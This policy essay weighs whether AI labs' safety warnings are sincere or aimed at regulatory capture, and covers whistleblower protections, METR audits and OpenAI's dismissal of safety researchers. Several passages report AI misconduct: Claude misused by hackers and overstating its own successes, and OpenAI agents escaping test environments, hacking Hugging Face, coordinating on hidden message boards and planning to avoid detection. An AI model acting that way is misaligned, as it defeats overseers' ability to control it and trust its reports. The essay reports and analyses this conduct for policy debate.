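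The spending also made OpenAI's position harder to interpret. In September 2026 the company was citing its own research as grounds for mandatory federal safety rules, while a network that its president had helped to fund was campaigning against candidates who favoured regulation. Brockman's donations were personal, but a legislator deciding how much weight to give Lehane's evidence could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's leaders wanted the law the company seemed to support.

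## When is a safety warning dismissed as self-interest?

A legislator who suspects that a lab has a hidden motive for its warnings can draw on the theory of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because these keep new competitors out.

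Critics of the frontier labs argue that warnings of extreme danger serve the labs' own interests. They say the warnings advertise the product, since people will assume that a model able to bring down a power grid can also write their company's software. In their view, the warnings also encourage laws that small rivals can't afford to follow, and the labs can shape those laws around tests they already run because officials depend on them for evidence. Critics add that focusing on distant dangers lets the labs avoid changing the products they sell today.

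The burden on rivals comes from fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for tests, lawyers and audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports a related motive described by a former congressional staffer, who said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

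*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it. This can happen without anyone lying, because an executive can sincerely fear AI, believe the world is safer if his company leads, and make money from both beliefs.

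The accusation is hard to prove, though. Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence produced a policy that harms the public interest. Tran and colleagues credit the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with the point that a rule isn't capture just because it suits a company. A warning by itself can therefore be at most an attempt at capture, and the details of four well-known warnings fit the accusation to very different degrees.

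### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a research paper, some samples of the model's writing and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. The best-known sample was a fluent news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI called this limited release an experiment in responsible disclosure and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

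Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. Others thought GPT-2 was a good but predictable improvement on earlier models. OpenAI got excellent publicity from newspaper reports that it had built something too dangerous to release. A month later it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

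OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In August, two young computer scientists from Brown University also published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. When researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's news stories, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for OpenAI's August version. The staged release therefore gave OpenAI some quantitative evidence that the last stage added very little danger of this kind.

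The charge of capture fits this case badly. OpenAI had no product that the warning could help sell, it asked for no law that would have hindered a competitor, and anyone with $50,000 could get around its restriction. The charge of self-promotion is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI publicised a danger that it had not measured. It could have found partners to run the Cornell study before the announcement. Sceptics still cite the episode when a lab holds back a model.

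### David Sacks and Jack Clark

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay based on a speech. He wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media) and that he was deeply afraid of where it was heading. Part of his evidence was that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes behaved as if it knew what it was. In a preamble, he wrote that his argument didn't depend on whether models are conscious. He took the behaviour as a symptom of something complex that developers can neither fully explain nor predict. He wanted labs to be more open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

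David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). California had enacted SB 53, with Anthropic's support, two weeks earlier.

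The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that it had supported exempting smaller developers from SB 53.

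Sacks was right that Anthropic used its influence over state laws, but his claim about start-ups is much weaker. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company has some duties if it trains a model with enough computing power, but very few start-ups can afford to do that. In his post, Sacks didn't name a start-up that the law had harmed. But Amodei's point about customers is only a partial answer, because it applies to start-ups that build apps on Claude and not to those that train competing models.

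Sacks had interests of his own. Gizmodo pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether businesspeople who would benefit from weaker rules were sincere when they alleged regulatory capture. An official who discounts Clark's warning because of his financial interest should discount Sacks's accusation for the same reason, and then examine the evidence each of them offers.

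Sacks made a better argument in July 2026, when he objected to describing Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. American developers, including the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and he said the label would put a dagger through American open-source development (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain directly if customers feared free ones. That is a good reason to ask for proof of copying, but it doesn't rule copying out.

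### The espionage report of November 2025

A month after this exchange, Anthropic published its report on the suspected Chinese state hackers who had used Claude. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each operation. It also admitted that some of the successes Claude reported were exaggerated, because the stolen passwords didn't work or the supposedly secret information was public.

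Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the news by demanding urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open models out of existence. Some security specialists doubted that the attackers had got so much more out of Claude than ordinary users could. Within a day, Anthropic had to correct its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

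LeCun's theory doesn't match the incident well. The attackers used Anthropic's own closed model, so the obvious lesson for a legislator was to regulate companies like Anthropic. The report advised security teams to try AI for defence and asked developers to share information about threats and improve their safeguards. It was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose product had done the hacking, though a story in which Claude does the work of a team of hackers is also flattering. LeCun himself worked for a company that had released open models.

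Security researchers made a stronger complaint, that the report left out technical traces of the attackers. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and it may have had good reasons to protect an investigation. But security companies often publish such traces. Anthropic could also have shown its logs to an independent specialist, who would report on whether they supported the estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

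The general warning looks sound a year later, given how well Mythos did in UK AISI's simulated network attacks. But those tests can't confirm what an earlier model did for real attackers in 2025.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent tests before release. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and that OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States on 21 September. An Anthropic engineer had recently resigned and publicly called for a pause.

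The Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, and pointed to the midterm elections and the money that labs and their investors stood to make when the companies sold shares to the public (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to please investors before those sales. He also said the largest labs could shut out rivals without any law by looking like the safest bet, because investors, chipmakers and cloud companies would then prefer to deal with them, and smaller labs would struggle to get money and computing power. He accused the labs of building a wall and "using the safety as the reason", in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

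Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected instead that talk of existential risk was pushing aside existing dangers, such as military AI systems that help to kill people. The Associated Press added data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking incidents to the list of subjects that the labs would rather avoid. The hacking incidents don't quite belong on that list, because they involved AI agents that escaped from their developers' test environments, an early and minor case of the loss of control that the chief executives were warning about. Shoker's example is stronger, because a law about catastrophic risk could easily not cover military use.

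An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply answers the point about timing well, since the company had supported mandatory tests in 2023, long before any share sale was close. OpenAI can't give the same answer, because Sam Altman told senators in May 2025 that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous. An official could fairly ask what had changed since then, and either the escapes of July 2026 or the share sale could explain it.

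Frightening statements don't obviously help to sell shares. They may persuade investors that a company's technology is powerful, but they also invite regulation that could delay its products. The warnings also annoyed President Trump, who dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and who could do more than anyone else to help or hurt both companies.

Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but that nobody should leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the labs' critics could share this position. A lab can be right about a danger and still propose a selfish remedy, so a legislator who rejects both together may ignore a real danger.

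### Rules that shut rivals out, or no rules at all

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom, as far as they knew, worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried more about weak or absent regulation than about excessive regulation. Only three discussed the use of policy against competitors, and two of those played it down. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which was enough to keep small companies out. The other said that AI developers weren't trying to build such barriers yet because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses.

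The second reason no longer holds, because labs now sell products to huge numbers of customers and are preparing to sell shares. The sample was also small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. But the lobbying record since then mostly supports the interviewees. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in the same bill, and Meta refused to sign the EU code. Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency is the strongest counterexample, although he wanted to spare smaller companies.

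The interviewees considered agenda-setting the most important channel of influence, naming it in 15 of the 17 interviews. Through it, companies can steer officials towards some harms and away from others, which is close to Shoker's complaint. Nine interviews covered information management, in which companies withhold unhelpful facts and promote helpful ones. Only one covered information overload, in which companies overwhelm officials with material. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured US AI policy.

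Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work can hold back binding rules. Labs present their evaluations as rigorous, which makes voluntary safety policies look trustworthy, but they also describe the science of evaluation as immature, which makes a law seem premature. More research makes the tests more prestigious but doesn't end the argument for delay. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that work on measuring AI risk was "nascent", and Anthropic used the immaturity argument against parts of SB 1047 in 2024.

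The two claims don't have to conflict. A smoke alarm can be reliable enough to justify leaving a building and still be useless for certifying that the building is safe. A lab is inconsistent only if it uses a test to declare a model safe enough to sell and then calls the same test too immature for a regulator to require. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques fail, or that companies always have a hidden motive. Their evidence is mainly what companies wrote, so it is stronger evidence of how the argument works than of its effect on law. They quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its safety policy would not disrupt the availability of its products. That policy later required stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, so it was more burdensome than the assurance suggested.

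Sacks thought that Anthropic used fear to get more regulation, while Yew and Judge worry that labs use safety work to get less. The two criticisms can apply to different companies, or to one company at different times, but they can't both explain the same request. An official can tell which one fits better by reading the clause the lab wants.

Comparisons with tobacco companies also suit a lab that plays down a risk much better than one that publicises it, because tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous. Researchers from Edinburgh and three other universities identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of AI and likened them to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Some methods probably are similar, such as paying for academic research.

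The most direct reply to the charge of self-interest is that technology companies rarely lobby for rules that keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls the industry "remarkably unlikely" to do so, but offers little support beyond an article about Amazon, which describes a company growing by working around existing competition law. One counterexample is from 2021, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that websites should have to operate systems for finding unlawful content in order to keep their legal protection. Critics said that small competitors would find this much harder than Facebook would. Ball accepts that regulated companies often shape rules in their own favour, and that officials find it hard not to defer to companies with better information. He adds that a central AI regulator would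 also attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors and other professions that want protection from AI. If so, rules that AI companies asked for could end up serving those professions instead.

### Telling a sincere warning from a strategic one

Nobody can observe a lab's motives, but a lab that didn't believe its own warning would have little reason to give up anything valuable, let outsiders check its claim, or ask for a rule that would restrict its own products. The four episodes differ on these three points.

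| Warning | What the lab gave up | What outsiders could check at the time | What it asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Some goodwill among researchers | The smaller model and selected samples | Nothing binding |
| Clark's essay, October 2025 | Some goodwill in the White House | Anthropic's published tests of situational awareness | No specific law; he wanted more openness from labs |
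| Espionage report, November 2025 | It admitted that its own product had carried out attacks | Very little | Nothing binding |
| Chief executives, September 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Some of the incidents, but not the pause | Regulate labs and test models before release |

The September warnings came with the most demanding request, but the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress around the same time made it difficult to block a model. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino explained that it left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new to turn into legal language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That is plausible, since the essay was only weeks old. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes catastrophic risk seriously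 and still thought the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because of how much state law it would override. A company that believed its own warning could have written such a bill as a compromise, but legislators would have found the compromise easier to judge if Anthropic had also shown them the law it wanted.

Because of the share sales that made people suspicious, congressional staff could compare what a lab tells investors about a danger with what it tells legislators. Anthropic had filed its registration document with the US securities regulator by late October. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document, while a lab risks much less by exaggerating in an essay. If a lab describes a risk as near and severe to one audience and as remote to the other, investors or legislators should ask it to explain the difference.

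### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei offered something closer to a sacrifice on 30 November 2026. He announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

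The delay will do little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is between a third and half of a day for each week of waiting. One would expect a small effect when other labs carry on and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues.

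This estimate measures how much later dangerous models would arrive, so it is poor evidence that the delay is only a gesture, though critics could easily use it that way. The delay's credibility as a signal depends on what Anthropic gives up, and a lab could give up a great deal without changing when dangerous models arrive. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. If Anthropic makes its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones the model by only a few days.

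The better objection is that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay hurt the company. Anthropic can use the idle chips for other research or to serve customers. It had also filed to sell shares about a month earlier, which gave it a strong reason to look responsible. A lab that thought its next model was perfectly safe might have accepted a six-week delay to improve its reputation with investors and a new Congress. If OpenAI's pause overlapped with Anthropic's, the delay hurt Anthropic even less, because neither company was losing ground to the other.

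OpenAI said in September that it had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing. A joint pause would slow AI development more than a pause by one lab, but it would reveal less about what each lab believes. It would also look more like the behaviour critics fear, since agreements between rivals to hold back production are highly suspect under competition law. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt labs from that law when they share information about threats, which is much narrower than permission to pause together.

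Anthropic's pause on releases is probably a more convincing signal than the training delay, because the pause postpones income and ends when the filters improve rather than on a particular date. The company still has a selfish motive, which is to avoid another forced withdrawal like the one in June, when the government made it withdraw Fable 5 over a weakness in the filters. Officials could learn more from the training delay if Anthropic published the security and alignment results it wanted to see before starting training in January and let CAISI or another outside evaluator confirm it had achieved them.

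## What happens when researchers go outside the company's official channels?

Many of Anthropic's employees probably know how much its training delay hurt the company, but most of what a lab tells governments goes through its policy staff and lawyers first. Some employees instead speak directly to an official, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public, usually because they think the company is hiding or understating a danger.

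Companies have good reasons to restrict this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. An employee who works on one part of a model may also report a problem without knowing that another team has already fixed it. Companies also want to protect their bargaining position. A lab asking a congressional committee for light rules doesn't want one of its researchers telling that committee that its monitoring has failed. That reason deserves much less sympathy from officials, but a broad confidentiality agreement protects the company's bargaining position along with its secrets.

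### The protests of 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for the company, refused to sign in 2024 with nearly $2 million at stake. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them.

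On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About half of them stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter argued that labs had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society (Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024)). Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried the signatories weren't illegal. They asked companies to:

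- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop withholding shares to punish it
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let employees discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

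The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee would decide when the other processes had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details. The criticism was fair, but giving details could have gotten them into trouble. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, credited the company with dropping its ban on criticism but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*).

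In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures covered by law. Securities rules forbid a company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people reporting possible violations to the commission. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge the agreements without showing that any model was dangerous, even though no law protected warnings about AI as such.

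### What the law protects

California's SB 53 was the first big change. Since January 2026, it has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that their company has broken SB 53 or created a specific danger of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

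A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would go further. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee could report to the company itself, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws.

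| Disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|
| A safety employee warns a federal agency about a possible catastrophe | Protected | Would be protected |
| The same employee warns about a danger that could badly injure 20 people | Not protected, unless the company has broken SB 53 | Would be protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| An engineer with no safety duties warns a federal agency about a possible catastrophe | Not protected | Would be protected |
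| An outside evaluator warns a federal agency | Not protected | Uncertain |
| An employee posts a warning online or talks to a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Other laws may protect some of these people, such as those who report a crime. Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger protection, give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might escape a test and break into another company's systems, as they did in July 2026. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee if they told the government. SB 53 might not, because the break-in fell far short of its definition of a catastrophe.

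In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released that month also had a section on whistleblowers. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). No federal protection written for AI employees appears to have become law by early December.

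### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). About 100 million people saw his posts (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

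Several current Anthropic employees agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also acknowledged Anthropic had no plan yet. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within the next few years.

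These posts contained no test results, and the general claim was old. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon and his colleagues added evidence that people who build the models also believe this. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was probably the most informative, because it reflected badly on his own employer. A general warning from Anthropic's staff is less informative, since the company was giving similar warnings itself.

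Coxon gave up his equity when he left, which suggests that he was sincere. The equity's value is unclear, because Solender gives no figure and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He could still be wrong about human extinction by the end of the decade. His work on pretraining gave him a close view of how quickly models were improving, but that forecast also depends on many other things.

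### How Congress reacted

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Coxon's warning gave them a reason to act quickly but little help in deciding what to do, and their proposals had little in common. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee.

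The senior Democrat on one committee was not persuaded. "I think he's wrong," the member told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is one member's opinion, but Democrats won both chambers in November, so that member may chair a committee in January. The member still supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would mean the member's staff didn't have to learn the subject.

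Both reactions make sense. Members who already wanted AI legislation could use the warning immediately, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict, but a sceptical member had no evidence in it to check. Coxon might have been more convincing to that member if he had described one failure he had seen at work, but that could have broken his confidentiality agreement.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing three senators, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, together behind one bill, but talks on it stalled later that month. The House had little time to act in any case, because it planned to meet on only four more days before the election. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor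 by 17 September.

Insiders got more chances to speak. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028. In his opening statement, which he published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he also quoted a recent public statement on AI risk by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher. A few days later Coxon and Kokotajlo appeared before New York's city council. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that former insiders gave the council stark warnings, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was. The companies may not have known. But a lab that cites a risk when it asks for a law should be able to give at least a range and explain where it came from.

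By early December, Congress had held hearings, drafted bills and formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety. It does not appear to have passed a law on the dangers Coxon described.

### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders can learn about a lab from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, without relying on the lab's lobbyists or dissidents. METR is funded by donations, although labs give it access to their models. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public but could not edit what METR wrote.

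In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI then brought in METR. METR's report in late August described agents that set up their own message board to coordinate and planned how to avoid detection. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal used the report in a letter to Altman, which also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation (Blumenthal, 2026). Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks.

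If the Times was right, METR could have done excellent work on the data it had and still missed much of what happened, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can't easily find out what it hasn't been shown.

Blumenthal's letter made good use of unofficial sources. It quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of every such incident. It also cited a post on X by Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, for the claim that the new GPT-6 Astra model was "less monitorable", meaning that its reasoning was harder to oversee. OpenAI could answer most of the senator's questions from its own records, which made them much harder to dismiss than a prediction of extinction. Eight days later, OpenAI announced that it had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models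 (PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026)), though the timing doesn't show that the letter prompted the announcement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues on its safety team, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The three published a four-page letter a week later, and OpenAI answered it on 9 October.

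OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company did not say what information was involved or who had received it.

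Each of the three gave a different account, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes:

| Person | Reason they say they were given, or believe | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |
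| Balesni | He believes the three put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |

They also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a news site. Their letter argued that such abrupt dismissals were harming OpenAI's open culture and making employees afraid to speak. They worried that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

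The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee who breaks a real rule may still be doing something useful, and the company may enforce that rule only against people who annoy it. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, but it could name the rule, or let an independent reviewer examine the case and publish a conclusion. METR knows what Korbak sent it, so it could help the reviewer decide whether he went beyond his role.

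OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, said the official reason was mainly that he had shared a document with outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* recounts his claim that the company told him an internal memo he wrote about its security was why he was fired instead of warned. Both cases depend heavily on the dismissed employees' own accounts, but they give current staff a reason to be nervous, whatever OpenAI intended.

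The law probably would not have helped Korbak much. METR is a private organisation, so telling it about a danger doesn't count as telling a federal authority under SB 53, and METR isn't on the federal bill's list of recipients either. Labs want evaluators to see their most sensitive evidence, yet employees who provide it have less protection than they would if they took it to the government.

OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic had announced in October that it was starting to give a METR team "employee-like access". This kind of access should make disputes like Korbak's less likely, because evaluators can look things up themselves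 instead of asking a contact who has to judge what he may share.

### What insiders add, and what they put at risk

Some of the most useful disclosures reveal very little. In Dye's model, labs can hide bad results because outsiders don't know whether a test was run. An insider who confirms that it was run removes that doubt, even without revealing the result. Blumenthal's question about earlier incidents worked in a similar way, since he had learned from one employee's remark that there was something to ask for.

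Other disclosures could do serious harm. If a researcher had objected to the secrecy over the cryptographic weaknesses and published the method, attackers would have had years to use it before everyone switched to new encryption. Even a careful employee may not know which detail an attacker lacks. Posting online is therefore the riskiest choice, and a confidential report to an official who understands the subject is much safer.

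Officials also hear from an unrepresentative group of employees. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, and those who stay may keep quiet because they disagree, are afraid or own valuable shares. An anonymous survey would help. METR has already surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI tools at work, and it could ask a similar group how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they feel free to report problems.

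Companies can respond to leaks by letting fewer employees see test results and incident records. This protects secrets, but it also means fewer people can notice mistakes or contradict the official account. A protected route for reporting to CAISI would give labs less reason to restrict access than repeated public leaks would, because the information would go to government scientists who already handle such information. But CAISI tests models only with the labs' consent, so it might hesitate to pursue a complaint against a company whose cooperation it needs.
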